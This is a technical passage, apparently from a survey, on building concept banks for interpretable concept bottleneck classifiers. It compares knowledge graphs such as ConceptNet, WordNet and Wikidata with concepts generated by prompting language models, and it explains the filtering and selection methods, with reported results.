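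The concept query would not return the triple about lawyers, because it skips RelatedTo. But IsA and HasProperty triples can express the same prejudice, and some image datasets have classes for people, such as "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in CIFAR-100. A stereotype in the bank could then appear in an explanation as a reason for a prediction.

Mehrabi and colleagues automatically filtered ConceptNet and retrained a model that generates new facts from it. The model's output became less biased, but human judges rated it lower in quality. A concept bank is easier to clean, since a person can read a few hundred terms and delete the offensive ones.

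### WordNet and Wikidata as alternatives

Two other graphs separate meanings from the start. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into sets called synsets. Wikidata, the database connected to Wikipedia, gives every item its own number, so apple the fruit is Q89 and Apple the company is Q312. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) compares both graphs with ConceptNet as sources of concepts.

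| | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Linguists and lexicographers | Volunteers | Volunteers and players, plus imported collections |
| Size | Over 100,000 synsets | Over 100 million items, about 23,000 of them classes | Over 8 million words and phrases |
| One entry stands for | One meaning | One identified thing or class | Usually one spelling |
| Most useful for | Broader and narrower categories | Separating meanings, finding images and text | Parts, materials and properties of familiar things |

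ImageNet's classes are WordNet synsets, so a WordNet search for either of its "crane" classes, the bird or the machine, starts from the right meaning. The search mainly returns categories, such as "wading bird" and "lifting device", which distinguish the two classes but don't describe what either looks like, just as "eating utensil" didn't describe what a spoon looks like. WordNet also records some parts and materials, including a dog's flag (its tail).

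Little of Wikidata is everyday knowledge. *CSKG* (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020) merges seven sources into one commonsense graph, and it includes only about 101,000 of Wikidata's roughly 900 million statements. The work also shows how difficult it is to combine graphs. Software proposed about 112,000 matches between WordNet synsets and Wikidata items, but students who checked them accepted only 57,145.

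Tětková and colleagues provide a decision tree for choosing a graph and stress that the choice depends on its use. They recommend ConceptNet for everyday properties of known classes and WordNet for exploring a subject at several levels of detail. For medicine, they point to specialised graphs such as PharmaKG. They query ConceptNet with the same five relations as the Post-hoc CBM, then remove duplicates, strip leading articles and drop terms of more than three words.

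Their own experiments use WordNet and Wikidata, and retrieve example images as well as names. A user who enters "house" first chooses among a building, a television drama, a music genre and the US House of Representatives. The system then shows examples and offers broader concepts, such as "building", and narrower ones, such as "cottage". Once the user is satisfied, the system collects images that editors have tagged with the chosen item or its subclasses on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media archive. For text classifiers, it collects sentences from Wikipedia articles instead. Contrasting these examples with random ones gives the concept vector, as in the Post-hoc CBM's labelled bank.

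### How stable the retrieved concepts are

Tětková and colleagues tested whether a concept vector depends on the random examples used for contrast. For "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", they drew ten random sets and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity was between 0.62 and 0.75 for the two image models and between 0.59 and 0.86 for the two text models. They call this high robustness. The vectors are much closer than unrelated directions would be, but a cosine of 0.62 is still an angle of about 52 degrees.

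Changing the source of the images mattered more. Vectors for five concepts, including "cat" and "bicycle", were built from Wikimedia images and then from Pascal VOC, an established labelled dataset. For the image model data2vec, the cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.15 to 0.35, or 0.2 to 0.5 after the model was fine-tuned for classification. In the network's later layers, the Wikimedia vectors still detected the concepts in Pascal VOC images with 65 to 85% accuracy, or 73 to 97% after fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing.

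Two vectors can both detect cats but point in very different directions. This is a problem for a CBM with fixed concept vectors, because the scores its final layer receives depend on which images were used to define "cat". An exact name from a graph specifies what the concept means, but it doesn't determine how the network represents it.

Accuracy was low and unstable for some concepts with 30 or 50 images per concept, and became steadier with 200 or more. The Post-hoc CBM's labelled bank had only 50 images per concept, which may partly explain its weaker results compared with ConceptNet, although the two studies used different networks.

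Tětková and colleagues also tested whether networks group concepts as WordNet does. They took three narrower concepts at a time, two from the same category and one from another, and checked which two vectors were most similar. The two from the same category were the most similar about 90% of the time for fruit and motor vehicles, but only about 60% for sport. They attribute the difference to the breadth of "sport", which WordNet divides into many more subcategories. A broad category is a riskier concept than a narrow one because its examples are more scattered in the network's representation.

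They also argue that expert-curated graphs return reliable and reproducible concepts, while language models such as GPT-3 can answer the same question differently each time, but they did not compare the two experimentally. Their argument fits WordNet best, since it is the only one of the graphs built mainly by experts. Volunteers constantly edit Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, so a search there is repeatable only on a saved copy, and one can save a language model's list just as easily. ConceptNet has a clearer advantage because it includes the source of each triple. If "bad breath" appears in an explanation, a user can look up which collection it came from and, for many volunteer entries, the original sentence.

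## Generating concepts by prompting a language model

A language model can list concepts for almost any class name, including the many that have no entry in ConceptNet. The only input required is a prompt, a written instruction that the model continues with text its training makes likely. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) describes generating concepts this way as the standard solution when no human supervision is available. It adopts the procedure that Oikarinen and colleagues introduced with the Label-free CBM.

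### The three prompts of the Label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues give GPT-3 three prompts for each class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reuses these prompts and prints them in full. Each prompt contains two sample answers. The table shows part of the answer for a beer glass and the ConceptNet relations that the prompt replaces.

| Prompt | From the sample answer for a beer glass | Relations it replaces |
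|---|---|---|
| List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class} | a handle, a sturdy base, clear or translucent color | HasA, PartOf, HasProperty, MadeOf |
| List the things most commonly seen around a {class} | beer, a bar, a coaster, a person | AtLocation, LocatedNear |
| Give superclasses for the word {class} | glass, container, object | IsA |

The first prompt combines four relations but covers only features that help to recognise the thing. ConceptNet's volunteers did not have this purpose, and wrote, for example, that dogs are loyal and have bad breath.

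The second prompt adds concepts for a class's typical surroundings. The usual ConceptNet query misses these because it skips AtLocation and LocatedNear, the relation between things found close together. The sample answer for a tench, a freshwater fish, lists a pond, a net, a rod, a hook and bait. Like the yard for a dog, these concepts may raise accuracy while making the classifier recognise fishing rather than the fish. Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt for CUB, so the CUB bank has fewer concepts for surroundings.

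The third prompt shares the weakness of IsA, since "container" describes a beer glass no better than "eating utensil" describes a spoon.

The prompts include sample answers that show GPT-3 the form of a good answer, a technique called few-shot prompting. In the first prompt, the samples describe a goldfish ("bright orange color", "a small, round body", "orange fins") and a beer glass. The prompt then repeats the instruction with the name of the new class, and GPT-3 continues the pattern with a list of short phrases. For "scuba diver", it returned a wet suit, flippers, a diving tank, and a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus. Oikarinen and colleagues delete concepts longer than 30 characters, which removes the last phrase, and the mask with it unless another answer mentions it separately. The sample answers stay the same for all datasets, so a new dataset needs only its class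 names.

However, the samples may also influence the content. Goldfish, tench and beer glass are ImageNet classes, so the prompt already contains an answer for each of them. "Object", the third superclass in the beer glass sample, appeared as a concept in a CIFAR-10 model, although it fits every image in the dataset.

Because GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, Oikarinen and colleagues ran each prompt twice and combined the results, for a total of six requests per class and 6,000 for ImageNet. They got 177 candidate concepts for CIFAR-10 and 9,087 for ImageNet. Filtering removed about half of the ImageNet concepts. Shi and colleagues used a later OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and got an average of 26 different concepts per CIFAR-100 class, or 17 after filtering. ConceptNet supplied about five per class for the same dataset. Many of the generated concepts recur in several classes,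 so the gap is smaller than it looks.

### Other ways to prompt

LaBo, the system in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), prompts GPT-3 for descriptions instead of lists. It uses five templates, one of which produces prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into phrases. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". LaBo then removes the class names and, by default, selects 50 concepts per class. This gives 10,000 concepts for CUB, compared with 211 in the Label-free CBM.

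Full sentences allow more detail than a list of short features. LaBo's concepts for the eared grebe, a water bird, include a black body with a long, slender neck. But sentences also contain explanations and opinions, which end up in the concept bank. One of the badger's top three concepts is that its short legs and long body make it an excellent digger, an ability that a photograph can hardly show.

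The wording of the prompt template affects which concepts the language model generates. Yang and colleagues wrote separate templates for UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, one of which prompts the model to describe how to perform the action. Some of the resulting concepts read like instructions. One of the three concepts with the largest weights for "archery" is the advice to keep the bow and arrows in a safe, dry place when not in use, which a picture of someone shooting an arrow cannot show.

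They also adjusted the templates for ambiguous names. When they prompted GPT-3 about the flower "bird of paradise" without further explanation, it wrote about birds. ConceptNet has the same problem with "crane", but adding a word or two to a prompt, such as "the flower", can resolve the ambiguity.

Each of these prompts covers only one class. GPT-3 may describe two similar species in the same words, which leaves the classifier no concept to distinguish them. Oikarinen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a barn spider that their model misclassified as a European garden spider, and they attribute the error to the lack of a suitable concept in the bank. With a contrastive prompt, the user names both classes and asks for the visible differences between them.

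The 200 species in CUB form 19,900 pairs, so it makes sense to start by contrasting those that a trained classifier confuses. Prompting then becomes a way to revise the concept bank. Contrastive prompting also relies on the classes differing in a way that can be described. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the patterns separating two snake species can be too fine to put into words. In such cases, the prompt might encourage the language model to invent a difference.

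Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, prompt for concepts at two levels of a class hierarchy. They first have GPT-4 sort the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 61 broader categories and the 200 species of CUB into 70. Then they use the prompts for features and surroundings at both levels, so that "dog" yields general concepts and "Tibetan mastiff" more specific ones. They leave out higher levels such as "animal", whose features would include being alive or breathing, because these are hard to find in an image. They also skip levels in between, such as "canine", because the concepts would differ little from those for "dog".

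Xie and colleagues' model predicts the correct class for 75.5% of ImageNet images and 75.4% of CUB images, compared with 72.0% and 74.3% for the Label-free CBM. The new, broader concepts cannot be the direct cause of this gain, because the part of the model that predicts individual classes uses the Label-free CBM's own concept bank. Without the training steps that tie the two levels together, accuracy fell to 72.0% on ImageNet and 73.9% on CUB. The gain therefore comes from the training method, and prompting by level contributes at most indirectly.

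Prompting by level may help more with the explanations. In a study with 50 participants and 35 ImageNet images, Xie and colleagues asked how much an explanation helped participants understand the model's answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations from their model averaged 3.39 and those from the Label-free CBM averaged 2.85. But the two models were also trained differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the broader concepts.

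A prompt can also start from concepts that people have already written. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) do this for text classifiers in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*. To predict whether a movie review is favourable, they began with four concepts: acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. They then asked ChatGPT what else matters in judging whether a movie is good, and its suggestions included the soundtrack.

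This prompt asks about the task as a whole, which suits a problem with only two classes, since a class such as "favourable review" has no parts or surroundings to list. The human concepts also give the language model more guidance than the goldfish sample, by showing how broad a concept should be and which ones the bank already contains. Tan and colleagues argue that this keeps out unsuitable answers and reduces the need for filtering, although they still discard concepts that rarely occur. However, the language model may stay close to the examples and miss other kinds of concepts.

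### Writing concepts from retrieved text

In the methods described so far, the language model relies on what it retained from training. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* that this leads to invented and missing concepts, so they supply the facts in the prompt. This is called grounding the model's answer in a text. It differs from concept grounding, which means detecting a concept in an image.

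Zhong and colleagues first build a "class knowledge base". For each class, they collect text from online reference works and specialist websites about the features people usually use to describe and recognise it. They then insert this text into a prompt that asks GPT-3.5-Turbo to describe what the class looks like based on this knowledge. The request is almost the same as LaBo's, so the main change is the added text. For the Acadian flycatcher, a small North American bird, the concepts include phrases that could appear in a field guide, such as "olive-green upperparts" and "whitish underparts".

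To test whether grounding helps, Zhong and colleagues take the highest-scoring concepts for each test image, for example ten for an image whose class has ten concepts in the bank. They use GPT-4o to judge which are relevant to the image and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge which are relevant to the predicted class. Two rows of their results appear to isolate the effect of the knowledge base, because both use plain CLIP for the scores.

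| Dataset | Relevant to image, without / with knowledge base | Relevant to class, without / with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.5% / 38.0% | 47.6% / 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.6% / 34.8% | 61.3% / 66.2% |
| CUB | 31.7% / 36.1% | 58.2% / 64.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 51.3% / 66.7% | 66.1% / 67.9% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 55.4% / 60.7% | 65.2% / 67.8% |
| SKIN-40 (skin diseases) | 10.2% / 40.8% | 25.3% / 55.1% |

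Grounding improves both measures on all six datasets, with by far the largest gain on skin diseases. That gain is consistent with the language model lacking specialist knowledge, but the large gain on CIFAR-10 is not, because GPT-3.5-Turbo can describe a cat or a truck with little help from a reference work. The two banks may also differ in the length, style or number of their concepts, which could affect the scores. For the second measure, the same model family both writes and judges the concepts. Neither measure directly checks whether a concept is true of its class.

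*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) reports a related test on medical images. Its system, KnoBo, retrieves passages from a collection of documents and has a language model turn them into questions about the image. The test covers four collections: medical textbooks, Wikipedia, StatPearls (articles written for clinicians) and PubMed (a database of biomedical papers). One question generated from PubMed was "Is there lung collapse?", and one from the textbooks was "Does the lesion have a waxy appearance?"

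Concept banks written from retrieved documents led to better results than banks from prompts alone, especially for skin lesions. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* attributes this to a lack of diversity in the prompted concepts, measured by how far apart the concepts in a bank are. PubMed was the best collection overall, ranking first for X-rays and among the best for skin lesions. Human ratings of the banks differ less clearly between collections. On one measure, all four collections scored between 3.67 and 3.87, and PubMed was ahead for skin lesions but tied for last for X-rays.

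Retrieval also lets a doctor who doubts a concept look up its source, because KnoBo keeps the search query and document behind each one. ConceptNet's triples can be traced in the same way.

Concepts grounded in a knowledge base can still be vague or invisible, even when the source text is accurate. For beef tartare, the highest-scoring concepts in Zhong and colleagues' model include "warm and appetizing visual impression", which could describe most dishes in Food-101, and "slightly granular feel", which one has to touch or taste.

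Researchers also use retrieval after the concepts have been chosen. De Felice and colleagues take their concepts from the prompts of the Label-free CBM and retrieve documents only to decide which concepts cause others, such as whether smoking causes bronchitis.

### Running the same prompts again

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the particular list of concepts GPT-3 returns. They generated the ImageNet bank again with the same prompts and filters, then trained a new classifier. The new bank had 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 in the original. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original bank. Training the original model three times gave a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so the difference is about as large as the variation from retraining alone.

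The explanations changed more. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the concepts behind the old and new models' predictions for two random images. Some concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries" for one image, appeared in both explanations but with different contributions. Others appeared in only one. All of them seemed relevant to the image. Two images are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a user could get different explanations for the same photograph from equally accurate models.

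Shi and colleagues measured the differences between the lists themselves. They ran the whole procedure five times for CIFAR-100 and compared all ten pairs of vocabularies. Since two runs rarely use identical wording, they turned each concept into a vector with a language model and matched concepts from the two lists one to one if the cosine of their vectors exceeded 0.75. The overlap is then

J = m / (a + b − m),

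where a and b are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of matched pairs. A value of 1 means that every concept has a match, and 0 that none has. The average was 0.48.

If both lists have n concepts, J = 0.48 gives m ≈ 0.65n, so about two thirds of the concepts in each list have a counterpart in the other. A threshold stricter than 0.75 would produce fewer matches and a lower overlap.

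Each of the five vocabularies combined two runs of every prompt, so combining two runs does not remove the variation. Some of the variation is deliberate, because Shi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, and its answers vary much less. They also did not record the seed, the number from which the random choices start, which they list as a limitation.

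Lowering the temperature makes a concept list easier to reproduce but no less arbitrary, because a slightly different prompt could still change it. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the original prompt on it. Anyone who publishes a classifier should therefore publish its concept bank too.

Repeated runs can also help identify the more dependable concepts. De Felice and colleagues ask a language model about a causal link ten times and keep the most frequent answer. One could likewise keep only the concepts that appear in most runs. The Label-free CBM instead combines its runs, so a concept that GPT-3 produced only once can enter the bank. This makes it less likely that an important concept is missing, but it also lets in more accidental ones.

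### Invented, invisible, generic and class-revealing concepts

Some generated concepts are false. Of the three concepts with the largest weights for the horned lark in LaBo, one describes a white horn on each side of the head and another describes black horns. The "horns" are tufts of black feathers. For the Barberton daisy, a top concept gives the scientific name of the common dandelion. Oikarinen and colleagues' candidate concepts for CIFAR-10 include legs with two toes pointing forward and two backward. Woodpeckers and parrots have this arrangement, but most birds have three toes in front and one behind.

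Yang and colleagues had crowd workers check concepts generated by a language model. For 20 classes from each of 11 datasets, the workers saw the five concepts with the largest weights, each alongside ten photographs of its class. On average, they found that a concept described only 24% of the photographs. A concept can be true of a class but match few of its photographs, since a bird's white belly, for example, may be hidden in most pictures. The tiny CIFAR images also made the task harder. The workers marked 8.0% of the concepts as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know.

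They marked another 4.8% as non-visual. The average hides large differences between subjects, and Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3's knowledge of the flowers in one dataset as largely non-visual. The top three concepts for "water lily" include its botanical family and its appearance in works of art. The Label-free CBM's bank for Places365 also contains non-visual concepts, such as "good acoustics". CLIP may still give this phrase a high score for a picture of a theatre, because texts about acoustics often accompany such pictures, but the score would then indicate that the picture shows a theatre, whatever its acoustics.

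Text written by people can yield worse concepts than a language model does. Yang and colleagues built two other ImageNet banks in the same way from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences, and the workers found more invalid concepts in both than in LaBo's. Definitions and encyclopedia articles cover much more than appearance. This may be why Zhong and colleagues have a language model extract what the class looks like from their collected text, rather than using the text directly.

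Generic concepts are true and often visible, but they fit too many classes. The CIFAR-10 candidates include "animal", "vehicle" and "a large body". The problem is more serious in medicine. LaBo's top concept for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is "dark brown or black in color", and its top three for melanocytic nevi, or ordinary moles, include "dark brown or black color". A doctor could not learn from this why the model suspects cancer. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* found a similar lack of diversity in prompted concepts for skin lesions.

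A class-revealing concept has the opposite fault, because it names the class it should help predict. Shi and colleagues show a photograph that their model wrongly classified as a barbershop, mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph contained no such sign. Setting the concept's value for that class to zero corrected the prediction. The Places365 bank of Oikarinen and colleagues includes the concept "the word 'bakery' in the name". Both groups delete concepts that are too similar to a class name, but longer phrases containing the name can evidently pass this filter.

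It is unclear which of these faults newer language models have reduced, because no study seems to have counted the faults while changing only the language model and keeping the prompt and dataset the same. Even the studies from 2026 use older models. Shi and colleagues use gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Zhong and colleagues use GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Xie and colleagues use GPT-4. The human ratings of LaBo are for concepts generated by GPT-3, so they probably overstate how often a current model would get a fact wrong.

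The other faults depend less on the model's knowledge. A better model would be unlikely to confuse a Barberton daisy with a dandelion, but it would still list bait for a tench if prompted for things seen around the fish. It could still name a barbershop's sign as an important feature, since the sign helps people recognise the place.

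## Filtering and selecting the candidates

Searching ConceptNet and prompting a language model both produce candidates without using the dataset's images, so the lists contain concepts that appear in none of the images. The lists also repeat concepts, because each query covers one class and many classes share properties. GPT-3's 9,087 candidates for ImageNet are too many to train on easily and far too many for a person to check.

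A filter needs only the phrases, the class names and the training images, so it works the same way wherever the phrases come from. Oikarinen and colleagues run the same five filters on lists from GPT-3 and ConceptNet.

### Five filters, from 177 concepts to 142

Oikarinen and colleagues applied the five rules to a new list of 177 candidate concepts for CIFAR-10. The table shows the rules and how many concepts remained after each one.

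| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it is longer than 30 characters | 174 |
| Similarity to classes | its cosine similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 164 |
| Similarity to other concepts | its cosine similarity to a concept already in the bank is above 0.9 | 154 |
| Presence in the images | its average CLIP score on the five best-matching training images is below a cutoff | 147 |
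| Accuracy of the learned neuron | the neuron trained to detect it matches CLIP's scores with a similarity below 0.45 | 142 |

The length filter deleted three concepts. One was the false claim about birds' toes, which it removed only because the phrase was long. Another was "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)", which is clumsy but names two visible parts of a cat. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reuses this filter with a limit of 30 tokens instead of 30 characters. A token is usually a word or part of one, so this limit would let almost any phrase through.

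Oikarinen and colleagues remove concepts that are too similar to the class names, combining similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. This removed "a cat", "a deer", "a horse", "a plane" and three versions of "car", all of which would have made the explanation circular. The filter cannot distinguish a broader category from a synonym, so it also removed "animal" for being too close to "dog" and "vehicle" for being too close to "automobile". Neither word identifies the class, since six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles.

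In LaBo, Yang and colleagues instead search the text for the class name and replace it with a general word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". They also delete phrases that contain all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for "carrot cake". A text search catches class names inside long phrases, where the similarity filter can miss them, but it does not catch synonyms.

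The filter for similar concepts made the most questionable deletions. Six of its ten were harmless, such as "the ocean" alongside "the sea" or "4 wheels" alongside "four wheels". But it also deleted "a large, muscular body", which fits a horse, and "a large boxy body", which fits a truck, because both resembled "a large body". The remaining phrase fits both a horse and a truck. Similarly, the filter deleted "large, bulging eyes", which suggests a frog, and kept "large eyes", which fits a deer just as well.

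When two phrases are similar, which one is kept depends on which was already in the bank. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead deletes the one that is less similar on average to the remaining concepts. The order in which phrases are added then doesn't affect the result, but this rule probably favours the more generic phrase.

The filter for presence in the images removed "passengers" and "several seats inside", which a tiny photograph of a car can hardly show. It also removed "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset has many horses and deer. The filter measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, and a weak response can mean that the thing is absent or that CLIP is bad at detecting it. Another phrase it removed was "a bit", which in GPT-3's output probably referred to the metal mouthpiece of a horse's bridle, though the phrase alone doesn't make that clear. The cutoff for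 this filter is the only one that varies by dataset. It is 0.25 for both CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet.

The last filter runs after part of the training. The Label-free CBM has one neuron per concept, trained to reproduce CLIP's scores for it. Let q be the neuron's outputs on all validation images and p the CLIP scores for the same images, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The similarity is

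sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry separately. It gives the images with the strongest responses most of the influence, since a standardised score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays 1. The filter deleted "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". The first four have little to do with CIFAR-10's classes. Wheels are on every car and truck, but "four wheels" was still in the bank.

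A neuron passes this test by agreeing with CLIP, even where CLIP is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers whether each neuron's concept name matched the ten ImageNet images that activated the neuron most. For the 4,505 neurons in the finished bank, the workers agreed in 76.4% of ratings and disagreed in 13.5%. The researchers did not collect ratings for the neurons that the filter had removed, so the study doesn't show whether 0.45 is the right cutoff.

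*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* describes a filter that brings in a second source of evidence. It uses images with captions and has a language model decide whether each caption matches the concept. If X is the image's concept score and Y is the language model's yes or no, the filter computes their mutual information,

MI(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable the scores are, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain once Y is known. If a concept scores equally high whether or not the captions match it, the mutual information is zero and the concept is a poor candidate. The filter keeps the K concepts with the highest mutual information.

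### What happens without the filters

Oikarinen and colleagues switched off one filter at a time and trained the model again.

| Filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| Without length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| Without similarity to classes | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
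| Without similarity to other concepts | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
| Without presence in the images | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| Without accuracy of the neuron | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56% | 177 | – | 9,087 |

On CIFAR-10, every model with fewer filters was more accurate, by 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points. The largest gain came from allowing concepts that resemble class names, as one would expect if the concept "a cat" helps to predict the class "cat". Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in LaBo, where leaving the class names in raised accuracy on all five datasets they tested, by up to 1.8 points.

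Removing a filter changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.04 points, except for the filter for similar concepts. Without that one, accuracy fell by about one point, and the final layer was less sparse than in the other models. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that their optimiser worked poorly with so many concepts. They couldn't train an ImageNet model on all 9,087 concepts because it needed more memory than they had.

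The filters therefore have little effect on accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues designed them to reduce the computation needed for training and to make explanations easier to read. On CIFAR-10, the filtered and unfiltered models differ by 0.3 points in accuracy. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight, although no CIFAR-10 class is related to beds. In the filtered model, the largest weights belonged to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel", which explain the classification by naming parts of a car instead of repeating the class name.

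Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cutoffs largely by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations. None of the filters checks whether a concept is true of its class or helps tell classes apart.

### Selecting a varied set of distinctive concepts

Deleting bad concepts one by one does not ensure that the remaining ones form a good set. LaBo generates far more phrases than it needs and selects k per class, 50 by default. For each class y, Yang and colleagues look for the subset C of the candidates S that maximises

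F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the selected concepts, and D(c) measures how well concept c discriminates between classes. The second sum runs over all candidates s and adds up each one's cosine similarity φ to the most similar selected concept. This second sum is high when every candidate is close to at least one selected concept, so it favors a diverse selection. The weights α and β balance the two sums.

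To calculate D(c), Yang and colleagues average the concept's CLIP score over the training images of each class and divide by the total, so that the shares p add up to 1. Then

D(c) = Σ p log p,

summed over all classes. This is the negative of the entropy, and it is highest when a few classes account for most of the score. With two classes, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.69, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33. Tapli and colleagues also use entropy to remove concepts, though their method picked out random words only a little more often than chance did.

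Trying every subset of 50 would take too long, but F is submodular, which means that its returns diminish. If A is a subset of B and v is a concept outside B, then

F(A + v) − F(A) ≥ F(B + v) − F(B).

F is submodular, meaning that a concept adds at least as much to a small selection as to a larger one that contains it. A greedy search starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the concept that raises F most. If a submodular function never falls when a concept is added, this search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. As written, F can fall because D is never positive. Adding the logarithm of the number of classes to every D fixes this without changing the selection.

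Suppose the candidates for "robin" are "red breast", "reddish chest" and "thin beak", and LaBo can keep two of them. All numbers are invented, D includes the added constant, and α and β are both 1.

| | D | Similarity to "red breast" | Similarity to "reddish chest" | Similarity to "thin beak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| reddish chest | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| thin beak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

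On its own, "red breast" scores 0.6 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 2.7, "reddish chest" scores 2.6 and "thin beak" scores 1.6, so the search selects "red breast" first. Adding "reddish chest" would raise the total to (0.6 + 0.5) + (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 3.3, while adding "thin beak" would raise it to (0.6 + 0.2) + (1 + 0.9 + 1) = 3.7, so the search selects "thin beak" next. "Reddish chest" would add 2.6 to an empty selection but adds only 0.6 after "red breast". Ranking by D alone would have selected both descriptions of the breast.

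CLIP's average scores differ little between classes, so D barely varies. This is probably why Yang and colleagues set α to 10 million or more. In several ImageNet runs, they set β to 0, which leaves out diversity.

The table compares the full score with simpler ways of selecting concepts. It gives the mean accuracy over 11 datasets for different numbers of training images per class.

| Selection | 1 image | 16 images | All images |
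|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.59% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
| Diversity only | 59.73% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Both | 63.03% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

Careful selection improves accuracy over random selection by almost four points with one image per class, but by less than one point with all the images. Choosing the concepts most similar to the class's images works worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them are redundant. The number of concepts matters more than the selection method. With all the images, accuracy is 78.95% with one concept per class, 84.66% with ten and 85.71% with fifty.

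LaBo's selection also favoured concepts that were less likely to describe the images CLIP matched to them, a problem that accuracy does not measure. Crowd workers looked at the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for each concept and marked those that it described. They marked an average of 14.1% of the images with LaBo's selection and 22.5% with random selection. LaBo's share was lower on nine of the 11 datasets. Yang and colleagues explain that the selection favours more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. For example, "black body with a long, slender neck" is more informative than "black body", but an image with a high CLIP score for it is less likely to match the description.

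### One list per class or one list for all

LaBo selects concepts for each class separately, while the Label-free CBM merges the concepts for all classes into one list before removing duplicates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* that both approaches cause problems.

Selecting concepts separately for each class creates duplicates. If airplanes, birds, dogs and horses each have their own list, "a tail" can enter the bank four times. Near-duplicates also get in, such as the two phrases for a dark brown or black colour that LaBo's bank has for melanoma and ordinary moles. CLIP will score the two phrases almost identically, so it means little which one gets the larger weight.

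A shared list avoids the copies but lets any class use any concept. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "body paint" and "doors". Selecting concepts separately for each class doesn't prevent this on its own, since LaBo's final layer still connects every class to every concept. In its CIFAR-10 model, one of the three concepts with the largest weights for "horse" is a large bed in the back for carrying cargo, which presumably came from the list for "truck".

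Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise, PS-CBM, in which related classes share a concept and unrelated ones do not. GPT-4o first lists concepts for each class from its name and four example images. PS-CBM then builds the bank in four steps:

1. It keeps a concept if its average CLIP score on the four best-matching images of its class is above 0.20.
2. It compares the scores of every two concepts across the training images and merges those that are nearly proportional. The search starts with the concept that has the most near-copies, keeps it and deletes the copies. The surviving concept then belongs to all the classes of the concepts it replaced.
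3. It limits the number of concepts that belong to only one class to K per class, with K between 0 and 8.
4. It labels a training image with a concept if the image's class is on the concept's list and the CLIP score is above 0.20.

Merging concepts by their scores instead of their wording could have kept "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" apart, since trucks score higher on the first and horses on the second. The method merges two concepts only if the cosine similarity of their scores exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. This is less strict than it looks, because CLIP's scores are all positive and close together. For example, if one concept scores 0.20 and 0.25 on two images and another scores 0.25 and 0.20, they rank the images in opposite order, but their cosine similarity is still 0.976. The method may also merge two different things that nearly always appear together,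 keeping only one of the names.

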